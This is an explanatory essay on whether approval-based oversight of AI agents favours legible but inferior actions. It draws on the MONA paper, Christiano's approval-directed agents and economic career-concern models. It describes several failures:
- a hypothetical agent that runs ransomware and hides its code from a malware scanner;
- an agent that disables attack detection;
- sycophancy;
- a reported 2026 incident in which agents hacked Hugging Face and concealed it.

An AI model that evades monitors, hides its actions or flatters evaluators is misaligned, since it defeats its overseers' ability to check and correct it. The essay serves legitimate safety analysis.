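# Does approval-based oversight push AI agents toward legible but inferior actions?

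## What is approval-based oversight, and what might it cost?

In approval-based oversight, an evaluator judges what an AI system proposes to do, and the system learns from that judgement instead of from what happens next. The evaluator may be a person, a panel or another AI model. The method matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps by writing and running code, sending messages or placing orders. Supporters like it because it removes some of an agent's incentives to cheat. But it may also teach the agent to choose actions the evaluator finds familiar or easy to assess over better ones.

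### How reward trains an agent

Developers train many such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, a program or a person gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make attempts with high rewards more common. The agent does not need to want reward in any human sense for this to work.

When a task takes several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to everything that follows it. Write r₁ for the reward at the present step and r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards at later ones. The procedure pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

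r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A dull-looking move that wins a game forty turns later therefore collects credit for the win, and nobody has to have foreseen the connection.

In outcome-based training, an agent's reward depends on measured results, such as a game won or a profit earned. In approval-based training, the reward is an evaluator's judgement of a proposed action, made without seeing its consequences. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse proposes moving half the stock to another city. An outcome-based reward would depend on how many deliveries later arrive late, while an approval-based reward would depend on whether a logistics manager thinks today that the plan looks sensible.

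Approval-based oversight leaves results out of the reward, even though the manager cares about them, because an agent can often raise the measurement without doing the job. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this reward hacking, which it defines as earning high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that is trained on profit and stumbles on ransomware, sending phishing emails from accounts it has set up. A scanner for malicious code would probably catch it. But if developers then use the scanner's verdicts as part of the reward, a capable agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, leaving the developers worse off than before.

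An evaluator who rates each step has a decent chance of stopping this without understanding it. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead contributors, explained on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that the preparatory steps of such a scheme tend to look weird for the task at hand, so an evaluator has no particular reason to reward them, even without spotting the scheme. This advantage is also the source of the difficulty, because a brilliant step can look weird too and may go unrewarded for the same reason.

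### Approval-directed agents and their relatives

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own method. In his sketch, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after thinking it over for, say, a few hours, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur chooses by these ratings rather than by pursuing a goal in the world, which Christiano thought would make mistakes milder. If Hugh rates carelessly, the likely result is a half-hearted assistant, whereas a mistake in specifying a goal could produce an agent that works against its owner.

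Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. He would take the detour only if Hugh rated a collapse far below a wasted half hour.

Christiano acknowledged that because Arthur does only what looks good to both himself and his overseer, the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur is much smarter than his overseer, some of his intelligence goes unused. Christiano considered this a serious problem, but one that trial and error could fix, and he hoped that evaluators could become more capable alongside their agents.

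The limit is looser than it first sounds, because Hugh may well recognise a good plan that he could never have thought of, just as a reader can admire a proof they couldn't produce. Farquhar and colleagues therefore hold that approval can take an agent past human performance, and further than imitating people would. But approval cannot easily lead Arthur to actions whose merit Hugh fails to see even when Arthur presents them to him.

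Like Christiano's agents, systems trained with two widely used methods learn from what somebody thinks of their work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read. Step-by-step supervision, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues developed further in 2023, grades the intermediate steps of a piece of work as well as the final result.

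Some developers, however, grade a step by letting the system continue from it and checking where it ends up, so the grade still depends on outcomes. And where training adds up the grades across steps, an early step can earn credit for making later grading easier. The MONA method removes that incentive by training each step on immediate reward plus the evaluator's forecast of the step's usefulness. A system can still flatter the evaluator within a single answer. RLHF is known for this failure, called sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they probably want to hear.

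### Legible, conventional, inferior

The worry in the title combines three properties that should be kept separate. An action is *legible* when the evaluator can judge its quality accurately with the time and knowledge available. It is *conventional* when it resembles what people have done and accepted before. It is *inferior* when the agent could have found an action that better served the evaluator's own goals.

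Legible actions are often conventional, but not always. A program might factor a 300-digit number by a method nobody has seen, and anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying. Conversely, a software update from the usual supplier may look like hundreds before it, but a security engineer who can see every bit of it may not be able to tell whether it contains an attack. An evaluator who favours what he or she can check will judge both cases correctly, while one who favours the familiar will wrongly doubt the factors and approve the update.

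Neither property makes an action inferior. The conventional way of doing many things is already the best one, and an agent that follows it in those cases loses nothing. Whether sound or mediocre, a plan is inferior if and only if the agent could have found a better one. The reference to the evaluator's own goals excludes mere disagreements about values. For example, a manager who turns down a lucrative fraud loses nothing in this sense, provided the manager did not want to profit by fraud.

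The standard example of an action that experts misjudged comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. Move 37 was better than the moves they would have recommended, but it was illegible to them when it was played. If a panel of Go masters had supplied AlphaGo's reward by rating each move without seeing the rest of the game, they would have approved of a more orthodox but inferior move. Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with their own method.

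But Go is an unusually favourable case for outcome-based training, because its rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Elsewhere, the same paper points out, a baffling strategy with a high score may be an excellent one that people overlooked, or a bad one that scores well because the score no longer tracks what anyone wanted. It also argues that there is no reason to assume human evaluators can generally tell which. Move 37 shows that expert judgement can miss a superb action, but not how often baffling actions are superb outside games.

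### Actions that work for reasons nobody can find

In an early forum exchange about Christiano's proposals, a questioner asked why an evaluator who cannot follow the rationale for an action should not give it a low rating. That would limit the agent to the evaluator's level, but a stronger evaluator could become available later. Alternatively, the agent could submit an explanation with each proposal.

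Christiano answered by supposing that experience shows some action works, but that finding out why is very hard. He thought such regularities might be important to how people act intelligently at all. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. An evaluator who insists on knowing why an action works would rule such actions out. Waiting for a stronger evaluator may not help, because by then a more capable agent will have found subtler actions that work for reasons even harder to understand. The agent's explanations may also fall short, since it may have learned from complicated patterns in a large amount of training data that a short explanation might not convey. An evaluator also sometimes needs a hint about why a proposal is *bad*, which the proposer has little incentive to give.

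The questioner then suggested that the evaluator could see that the action works and approve it on that basis. Christiano replied that this brings back the original danger. Someone who rewards a security agent whenever no attack appears to have happened may end up with an agent that disables attack detection. The evaluator sees only whether the action appears to have worked, and the agent may know more about what actually happened.

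He also doubted that anyone could separate actions the evaluator understands from those it does not, as the questioner wanted, because every action has some consequences nobody has thought of. He granted that evaluators constantly approve things because similar things have turned out well before. Giving up this reasoning would make the agent less capable than its rivals, but keeping it brings back some of the risk, even when no one looks at the result of the particular action. This argument isn't backed by measurements, but it seems to show that careful evaluators face the problem too, not just lazy or timid ones.

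### Where the losses occur

"Inferior actions" can come about in three ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

The agent may make its work easier to follow but less accurate. For example, an agent might predict loan defaults from several hundred interacting signals, while its evaluator can follow only about five. The agent will earn more approval with a forecast that uses five signals, but that forecast will be worse. This can happen even when the evaluator judges the simpler forecast correctly. The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to produce work that a weaker checker can verify. Developers can measure it by comparing the model's accuracy before and after that training.

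Alternatively, the agent may propose the better action in full and the evaluator may reject it, as the panel of masters would have rejected Move 37. The mistake is then in the evaluator's judgement, and it leaves a record. Someone can review the rejected proposals, test a sample where that is safe, and count how many would have succeeded. A better evaluator could start accepting the good ones immediately.

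The loss is hardest to see when the agent never learns the unusual strategy. An agent that gets no credit for opaque proposals during training will stop making them. Farquhar and colleagues add that such strategies probably have other drawbacks, so training would not preserve them. They acknowledge that their agents will not learn harmful strategies that people cannot comprehend, but will also miss "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". In that case there are no rejected proposals to examine, and replacing the evaluator after training does not restore the missing skill. Detecting the loss requires a second agent trained on outcomes and a task whose score everybody trusts. Go has such a score, but running a company doesn't.

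### Why the question is live

At least one large developer has said openly that it will accept a tradeoff of this general kind. When Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in draft on 14 September 2026, turns that intention into rules.

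According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027 onward. A code of conduct is not the same as approval-based training, and a company could enforce one in several ways. But if a violation counts as failure even when the task succeeds, someone's judgement of the conduct overrides the measured result, so it matters how well that person can judge.

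The case for accepting the drawbacks of approval-based oversight has also grown stronger. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method on the systems of the day because the downside risks were still limited. In July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called the episode "a warning shot". It suggests that the downside risks are no longer so limited, but it is not evidence of how many good actions an evaluator would reject. The longest record on that question concerns people. Economists have spent decades modeling career concerns, meaning a decision-maker's interest in what observers will conclude about his or her ability.

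## Why would an expert who wants to look able choose the conventional action?

The standard model of career concerns is in the economist Bengt Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), written in 1982. Holmstrom was testing Eugene Fama's suggestion that managers may not need bonus schemes to make them work, because employers remember how they performed. He found some truth in this, but also found that the same concern for reputation can make managers turn down good projects.

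### Working hard to look able

In the model, a manager's output in a given year is

y = η + a + ε

where η is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Nobody knows η, not even the manager, and employers cannot see a. They pay him in advance whatever they expect him to produce, so this year's output matters to him only through what employers will conclude about his ability. To reach that conclusion they work out how much effort a manager in his position would make, subtract it from the output, and treat the remainder as a noisy reading of η.

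A version with a single period, from Jiang's *Module 3*, a set of lecture slides at Duke University, has a short solution. If effort costs the manager a²/2, he chooses

a = h_ε / (h_ε + h₁)

where h_ε is the precision (one divided by the variance) of luck, and h₁ is the precision of employers' initial beliefs about his ability. The fraction equals the share of the variation in output, after subtracting effort, that comes from ability and not from luck. The efficient level of effort is 1, so if ability and luck vary equally the manager makes half the effort he should.

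Employers expect this effort, so it doesn't fool them. But a manager who slackened would look less able than he is, so he has to keep up, which Holmstrom compares to a rat race. Over a long career, the effort fades as employers become sure of his ability, unless that ability keeps changing. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics in this part and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

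### Investments as tests

The harm appears when managers choose projects. Part of a manager's talent is spotting good investments, so employers judge him by how each one turns out. Suppose employers think there is an even chance that he is talented. Project X succeeds 90% of the time under a talented manager and 10% of the time under an untalented one. Project Y succeeds 55% of the time under a talented manager and 45% under an untalented one. Overall, each project succeeds half the time. If he chooses X, employers will put the probability that he is talented at 90% after a success and 10% after a failure. If he chooses Y, they will put it at 55% or 45%.

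The average is 0.5 in both cases, because observers who reason correctly cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction. A manager who dislikes risk therefore prefers Y to X. He does even better by investing in nothing and reporting that he found no worthwhile project. He doesn't consider how much money each project would earn, though that is the firm's main interest.

Holmstrom then dropped the assumption that the manager dislikes risk, and the result got worse. The manager now has one project, which earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. It succeeds half the time if he is untalented, and with probability s if he is talented. Only he knows s, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm wants him to invest whenever s exceeds one half.

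Suppose employers expect him to follow that rule. They then reckon that talented managers who invest succeed three times in four on average. If employers start from even odds that he is talented, a success raises his reputation to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. But a manager whose s is barely above one half succeeds only about half the time, so his expected reputation from investing is 0.47. Doing nothing keeps it at 0.5, so he turns the project down. Employers who anticipate this expect even better projects from anyone who does invest, which makes the next-weakest project unattractive too. Employers' expectations match what managers do only when nobody invests, so that is the only equilibrium. Holmstrom likened it to George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers' doubts about quality can drive good cars off the market.

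This result holds only if inaction is not evidence about a manager's talent. In the example, talented and untalented managers come across good projects equally often, so a manager who takes on no project loses no reputation. Holmstrom acknowledged that if talented managers tended to find better prospects, taking a risk would itself be a sign of talent.

### The two-action case

In both of Holmstrom's investment examples, employers eventually see whether the project succeeded, but an evaluator in approval-based training does not. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes observing an expert's action from observing its consequences.

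An expert must choose between actions A and B. Everyone knows that A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Half of all experts are able and always receive a correct signal about which action is right, while the other half receive a signal no better than a coin flip. No expert knows which kind he is. Each wants only to make observers as confident as possible that he is able.

Suppose the expert receives a signal for B, which happens in 40% of cases. That 40% is made up of 22.5% in which B is right and 17.5% in which A is right. Given the signal, B is therefore right with probability 0.225/0.40 = 0.5625, and anyone who wanted the right answer would choose it.

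Now suppose observers see only his action and expect him to follow his signal. Able experts get a signal for A 70% of the time and the others get one 50% of the time, so choosing A is evidence of ability. Observers will put the probability that he is able at 0.35/0.60 = 0.583 if he chooses A and 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 if he chooses B. Every expert who wants to look able therefore chooses A, whatever his signal, and accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

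When every expert picks A, nobody's reputation improves. Once observers realise what is happening, they can't use the choice to find out who is able, so they still give each expert a 0.5 chance of being able. But no single expert can go back to choosing honestly without risking their reputation, as long as observers would still read B as a sign of a poor expert.

If observers always learn whether the expert was right, the expert again does best by following the signal. Observers will think a correct expert is able with probability 2/3, and they will know that a mistaken one is not. After a signal for B, choosing B therefore gives an expected reputation of 0.5625 × 2/3 = 0.375, while choosing A gives 0.4375 × 2/3 = 0.292. With these numbers, however, observers must learn the outcome in at least five cases out of seven before an expert with a signal for B will choose it. Prat proved more generally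 that the more likely observers are to see consequences, the more freely they can watch actions without causing conformism.

If A is right with a probability p between 0.5 and 0.75, universal conformism reduces accuracy by 0.75 − p. The loss is largest when the two actions are almost equally promising. But the incentive to conform is weakest then, so large losses occur in this model only if experts care about almost nothing except how they look. At p = 0.51, choosing A over B improves an expert's reputation by only 0.01, so he'd stay honest if being right mattered to him even a fiftieth as much as the difference between looking certainly incompetent and certainly able. At p = 0.7, it would have to matter 1.67 times as much.

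### When seeing the result is not enough

In Prat's example, experts conform even though observers see both the action and its result. The truth is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. An able expert always recognises a yes, but when the truth is no, his signal is a coin flip. Other experts' signals are always coin flips. If experts reported their signals honestly, observers would put the probability that an expert is able at 2/3 if he correctly said yes and at zero if he wrongly said no. When the truth is no, either answer would leave that probability at 1/2. Saying yes therefore looks at least as good as saying no whatever the truth is, so every expert says yes, and accuracy falls from 5/8 to 1/2.

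In this example, yes and no are equally likely to be right. The experts give the answer observers expect from an able person, which need not be the more likely answer or the majority view. Experts would stop conforming if the able ones mistook a no for a yes less often, at most a quarter of the time.

Observers can also solve the problem by looking only at the outcome. If they learn whether the expert was right, but not what he said, his reputation is 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure, so he does best by following his signal. This remedy is hard to stick to because, once the expert has acted, observers always learn more about him by looking at the action. They learn most in exactly the cases where expecting to be watched does the most damage. Prat suggested that this may be why freedom-of-information laws in over thirty countries allow some secrecy while a decision is still being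 made.

Observing consequences can even do harm. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden point out that an expert who wants to be proved right will choose the action most likely to match the truth, which is a poor rule when one mistake does far more harm than the other. Christiano's agent Arthur drove across the bridge for much the same reason.

### Safety in numbers

Observers can also compare an expert with his peers. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), two managers make investment decisions in turn, and the second copies the first, ignoring substantial private information of his own. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is misleading, because they are reading the same evidence, while poor managers' signals are unrelated noise. Observers therefore suspect that at least one manager is poor if the second contradicts the first. If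 he copies and both fail, they may conclude that the evidence would have misled any smart person.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the argument needs smart managers to share their errors only in a special case. Suppose there are experts of the same two kinds as before, and an investment that will succeed with probability 0.6. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad one. The two signals cancel out, so the probability of success is 0.6 again. If observers expect honesty, investing gives the second manager an expected reputation of 0.4 and staying out gives him 0.27, so he invests. But if a success earns $1 million and a failure loses $2 million, his investment loses $200,000 on average, and his investors would have stayed out if they had seen both signals. Observers judge him on whether he was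 right, so the size of the loss doesn't count against him.

Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish reputational herding from statistical herding, where people follow their predecessors because the earlier choices contain more information than their own signal. Someone who herds for that reason is doing the best he can with what he knows. Analysts who all recommend the same share may be protecting their reputations or may have learned from one another, so field tests have to do more than show that experts agree.

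Comparison with peers can favour the conventional method even when it is worse. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, considers managers who can keep their industry's standard method or adopt an innovation that is more likely to reach any given level of performance. Some luck, such as a jump in fuel prices, affects everyone who uses the standard method. Observers can allow for that luck by comparing these managers with one another, but they have a much rougher benchmark for a lone innovator.

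Suppose also that firms dismiss managers whose assessed ability falls below some threshold. An average manager who would pass an accurate assessment has nothing to gain from a noisy one, so he keeps the standard method. A very able manager would pass by a wide margin, so he can choose the innovation for its better odds. A very weak manager would probably fail an accurate assessment, so he also innovates, because a noisy assessment gives him his best chance of keeping his job.

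Zwiebel's average manager wants an accurate assessment while Holmstrom's cautious manager avoids one, because Holmstrom's can escape assessment by doing nothing and Zwiebel's cannot. Only Zwiebel's manager prefers the conventional action *because* it is legible. Holmstrom's wants to give employers as little as possible to judge him by, and this motive can also shape how experts give advice.

### Simple advice and safe advice

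Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an adviser who can either recommend an action outright or attach a condition to it. A doctor, for example, might tell a patient to take a drug, or to take it only if a certain symptom appears. The drug has an even chance of being the right choice, so the plain advice is right half the time. In one of Davies's numerical examples, one doctor in four is competent. A competent doctor's condition leads to the right choice 90% of the time, while an incompetent doctor's does no better than chance, so conditional advice is right 60% of the time overall.

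Conditional advice also tests the doctor's competence. If it works, the patient's belief that he is competent rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and if it fails, the belief drops to about 0.06. The average is still 0.25, so the doctor avoids the condition only if he minds losing reputation more than he values gaining it. If his satisfaction grows with the square root of his reputation, he switches to the less accurate advice once a perfect reputation is worth more than 3.07 correct decisions to him. Davies considers such a figure plausible, since an adviser who is patient and expects ten more consultations may value accuracy in them more than seven times as much as accuracy in the present one. The doctor always gives the condition if his satisfaction grows linearly with his reputation, or faster as his reputation rises.

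Davies deliberately assumes that the patient in his model understands conditional advice and follows it without mistakes. This rules out the most obvious reason for simple advice, that the patient couldn't handle anything more complex. So simple advice from experts doesn't prove that their audience needed it to be simple.

In Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), experts become more cautious as their standing rises. An expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about him, and his reputation stays where it was. If the client takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked. Write G for what he gains from a visible success, L for what he loses from a visible failure, and b for any bonus paid on success. He recommends the risky option only if he thinks it will succeed with probability at least

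L / (G + b + L).

Suppose a little-known adviser would gain 0.1 in reputation if a risky option succeeded and lose 0.1 if it failed. He recommends it when its chance of success is at least 50%. An eminent adviser might gain only 0.05 from a success and lose 0.3 from a failure, so he recommends it only when the chance is at least 86%. A bonus of 0.25 for success would lower his threshold to 50%. The model implies that senior experts recommend risky options less often than juniors do, but succeed more often when they do.

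The direction of this result comes almost entirely from the assumption that failure becomes more damaging, relative to the benefit of success, as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which this assumption fails and the relation between reputation and caution can reverse. They also mention that clients follow eminent experts more often, which makes those experts' failures more visible. But the probability of being followed multiplies the gains and losses equally, so it cancels out of the formula.

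### When the boss's opinion is the only yardstick

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the basic idea. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design setting. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever find out the true number, the boss can reward hard work only by paying the employee more when the two estimates are close.

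That works well if the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. But suppose his own measurements point to 100, and a remark suggests that the boss believes 80. To be paid, he has to predict the boss's number, and his best prediction lies between the two, so he reports perhaps 90. The boss loses part of the information he paid for. The boss could offer a flat wage instead, which would make the employee honest but give him no reason to work hard. Prendergast concluded that, for this reason, firms may sometimes do best to give up incentive pay.

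In this argument, the employee conforms because the boss can check the report only against their own opinion, not because of reputation or fear of risk. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that the boss need not choose between effort and honesty, because "integrity contracts" can secure both. Their result suggests that the problem lies more in the payment rule than in subjective evaluation itself, but the boss still needs a better rule than rewarding agreement.

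An adviser may also shade a recommendation to get it accepted. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser knows how good several projects are and ranks them as the decision-maker would. They differ only in that the decision-maker, unlike the adviser, also values the option of doing none of them. If that option is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards whichever project will look better to the decision-maker once recommended, even when another project would be better for both of them. The project he favours may have the lower expected value. If the decision-maker cannot make payments, even the best available procedure involves some pandering.

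### Why a newcomer might exaggerate

Other models predict the opposite of conformism. In Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), a manager invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative, unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives.

Suppose everyone expects a product to sell 100 units, and a new manager's private evidence points to 120. A fast learner has good evidence, so he plans for 116, while a slow learner has poor evidence and should plan for 104. Observers infer from a bold plan that the manager has good evidence, so a slow learner who wants to pass for a fast one will plan for more than his evidence justifies. A newcomer who stayed at 100 would look as though he had noticed nothing. In later years the same concern makes him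 reluctant to change his plan much, because a large change would suggest that his earlier evidence was poor. Prendergast and Stole stress that their results come purely from what observers learn about competence and don't depend on whether rewards rise faster or slower as reputation grows.

Judges may have a similar reason to be bold. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, assumes that an evaluator finds out whether a judge read the law correctly only if someone appeals, which depends partly on the judge's decision. Levy finds that judges who care about their reputations are too "creative" and contradict earlier decisions more often than they should. Like Davies's doctor, these judges choose how much to expose themselves to a test of their ability, but they seek that test, in the form of an appeal, while he avoids his.

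Holmstrom had expected such exceptions. He noted that a manager who privately knows employers undervalue him would take risks to prove himself. Gambling with one's reputation also becomes more attractive if stars earn far more than people who are merely good.

### What decides the direction

Experts who conform and experts who exaggerate are both doing what observers would expect of an able person. What that is depends largely on the kinds of mistakes less able people make.

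In the two-action case, the less able experts flipped coins, so they got a signal for B half the time, although B is right only 30% of the time. Choosing B therefore made an expert look less able. If they instead never notice exceptions and always get a signal for A, only able experts ever get a signal for B. Observers who expect honesty will then be certain that anyone who chooses B is able, and will put the probability that someone who chooses A is able at 0.41. An expert who cares only about reputation now wants to choose B, the *unconventional* action, even when his signal favors A.

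Prat's algebra covers both versions. Let p be the probability that A is right. Let d be how much more often able experts get a signal for A when A is right, and e how much more often they get a signal for B when B is right. A signal for A is good news about ability only if

p × d > (1 − p) × e.

With the coin-flippers, d and e are both 0.5, and the comparison is 0.35 against 0.15. With experts who never notice exceptions, d is 0 and e is 1, so the comparison is 0 against 0.3. Which case is more realistic varies between professions, and perhaps within them. A common diagnosis makes a doctor look able if bad doctors suspect rare diseases too often, but an unusual diagnosis does so if bad doctors never think of rare diseases.

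The pull towards conformism also depends on what experts know about their own ability. Prat's experts don't know how able they are, so they can't use a bold choice to show confidence. When he gave them some information about their ability, the pull weakened but his main results held. The range of available actions also matters. A manager who chooses how much to invest can go a little further than his evidence supports, but an expert who can only say A or B can't exaggerate by degrees.

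In Davies's model and in Holmstrom's first investment example, experts avoid being tested if they would lose more from a fall in reputation than they would gain from an equal rise, and they seek tests if they would gain more. In the two-action case, experts conform even though they would lose only as much from a fall as they would gain from an equal rise.

Finally, whether experts lean towards conventional or unconventional actions depends on what observers use to judge them. Results can restore honesty, but only if observers see them often enough, and they can mislead when some mistakes are much worse than others. If observers see only an expert's actions, they may encourage either caution or showing off, depending on how they think less able people behave. Prendergast's employee faces a simpler problem because he is judged only against his boss's opinion, so he shades his report towards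 whatever he thinks the boss believes. The report will therefore be too conventional or too eccentric, depending on the boss's views.

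## Do experts who are being judged play safe in practice?

Some models predict that career concerns make people cautious and others that they make people showy, so we need data to find out which is more common. Agreement among experts proves little by itself, so most researchers have compared people whose careers depend heavily on the next judgement with people whose careers depend on it less. Newcomers have short records, so a single bad year changes employers' opinion of them more than it would for veterans. Newcomers should stay closer to the crowd than veterans if career concerns lead to conformism, and stray further from it if Prendergast and Stole are right about impetuous youngsters.

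### Fund managers

Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), followed 453 managers of American growth or growth-and-income funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" who lost the fund and then managed less money than before, or none. About 15.5% of managers met this definition in a typical year, though some may have left by choice.

Poor results put younger managers' jobs at greater risk. A manager of average age (about 44) who trailed the market by ten percentage points was about 7 percentage points more likely to lose the job. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points.

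Employers also seemed to judge the portfolio itself. Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund's split across ten industry sectors differed from the average split of similar funds. Among managers with the same returns, a 35-year-old with a split one standard deviation more unusual than is typical was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose the job if the fund trailed the market. If the fund beat the market, the estimated increase was 2 points, which could be due to chance. For a 45-year-old, the increases were 2.7 and 0.4 points. On these estimates, an unusual split did not improve a young manager's chances of keeping the job.

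Younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios. The typical fund differed from its peers about as much as a fund that held 14 percentage points more in technology than they did, 14 points less in utilities, and the same share in everything else. For a manager ten years younger than average, both gaps would be about 12.5 points, or 11% smaller. Two measures of risk-taking gave similar figures. The effect is clear but small, and age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only about a tenth of the variation in boldness.

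The pattern of firings has several other possible explanations. Older managers may be entrenched. Fund companies may fire managers to please investors, whatever they think of the managers' ability. In the data, changing managers after a bad year seemed to cut the resulting outflow of money by about half. A company that sells a growth fund has also more or less promised customers a style of investing, and may punish a manager who departs from it. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after heavy criticism of his large bets on technology stocks and later on bonds and cash, even though his overall record was outstanding.

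As Chevalier and Ellison point out, managers have the same reason to be careful whichever explanation is right. But an employer who enforces a promised style isn't judging anyone's ability, so the evidence supports the reputational models less than it supports the simpler claim that people avoid what their judges punish. Older managers may also be no braver than younger ones, since their employers may just give them more freedom.

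However, a later study of a large sample of fund managers, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, found that managers who had done much better or much worse than their peers were the most likely to increase their risk, while those in the middle were more careful. This resembles the pattern in Zwiebel's model. All else equal, managers took less risk when they were in greater danger of losing their jobs.

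### Analysts and economic forecasters

Stock analysts forecast companies' profits, and anyone can compare their forecasts with the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew about these risks.

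Beginners also tended to publish later than their older colleagues, which is another possible explanation for their conventional forecasts. Someone who publishes late can learn from the forecasts already out, and ought to move towards them if they contain good information. But this doesn't explain why employers punished beginners more for being bold.

Employers don't always reward caution, however. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. For analysts who covered shares that their own firm was underwriting, accuracy mattered less and optimism more. The firm had an interest in good news because it was selling the shares. Like the employee in Prendergast's model, these analysts did well by leaning towards what their employer wanted, even though that meant departing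 from the consensus.

Macroeconomic forecasters seem to grow bolder with age. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Lamont studied roughly two decades of year-end predictions that *Business Week* collected from dozens of forecasters. As forecasters grew older and more established, their predictions became more extreme and less accurate. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that "what they get paid for is their reputation". An established forecaster may gain more from attracting attention than from being slightly more accurate. But forecasters may also get worse with age for other reasons, such as loyalty to a model that no longer works.

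Stark's *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated an early version of the test with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and contradicted the original result. Stark thought a difference in how the two surveys worked could explain both results. The difference is probably that *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia survey keeps individual answers anonymous. If so, the failed replication supports Lamont's explanation, because an anonymous forecaster has no reputation to manage.

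Forecasters in general don't look timid either. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found that individual professionals typically revise their forecasts too much when news arrives. This suggests that any pull towards the conventional forecast is often weaker than other biases, though beginners may still conform.

### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

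Age and experience are imperfect measures of how much people worry about being judged. A change at the Federal Reserve let researchers compare the same people before and after they learned that outsiders would read what they said.

The nineteen officials on the Federal Open Market Committee set US interest rates. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for all their future remarks. Greenspan had warned that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

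Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. When members discussed interest rates after the change, they asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer statements, but spoke 30% more words, so their statements were longer on average.

But a lot else changed in those years, including the economy. From 1993 the Fed also lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with members who had about twenty more years of experience at the Fed. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

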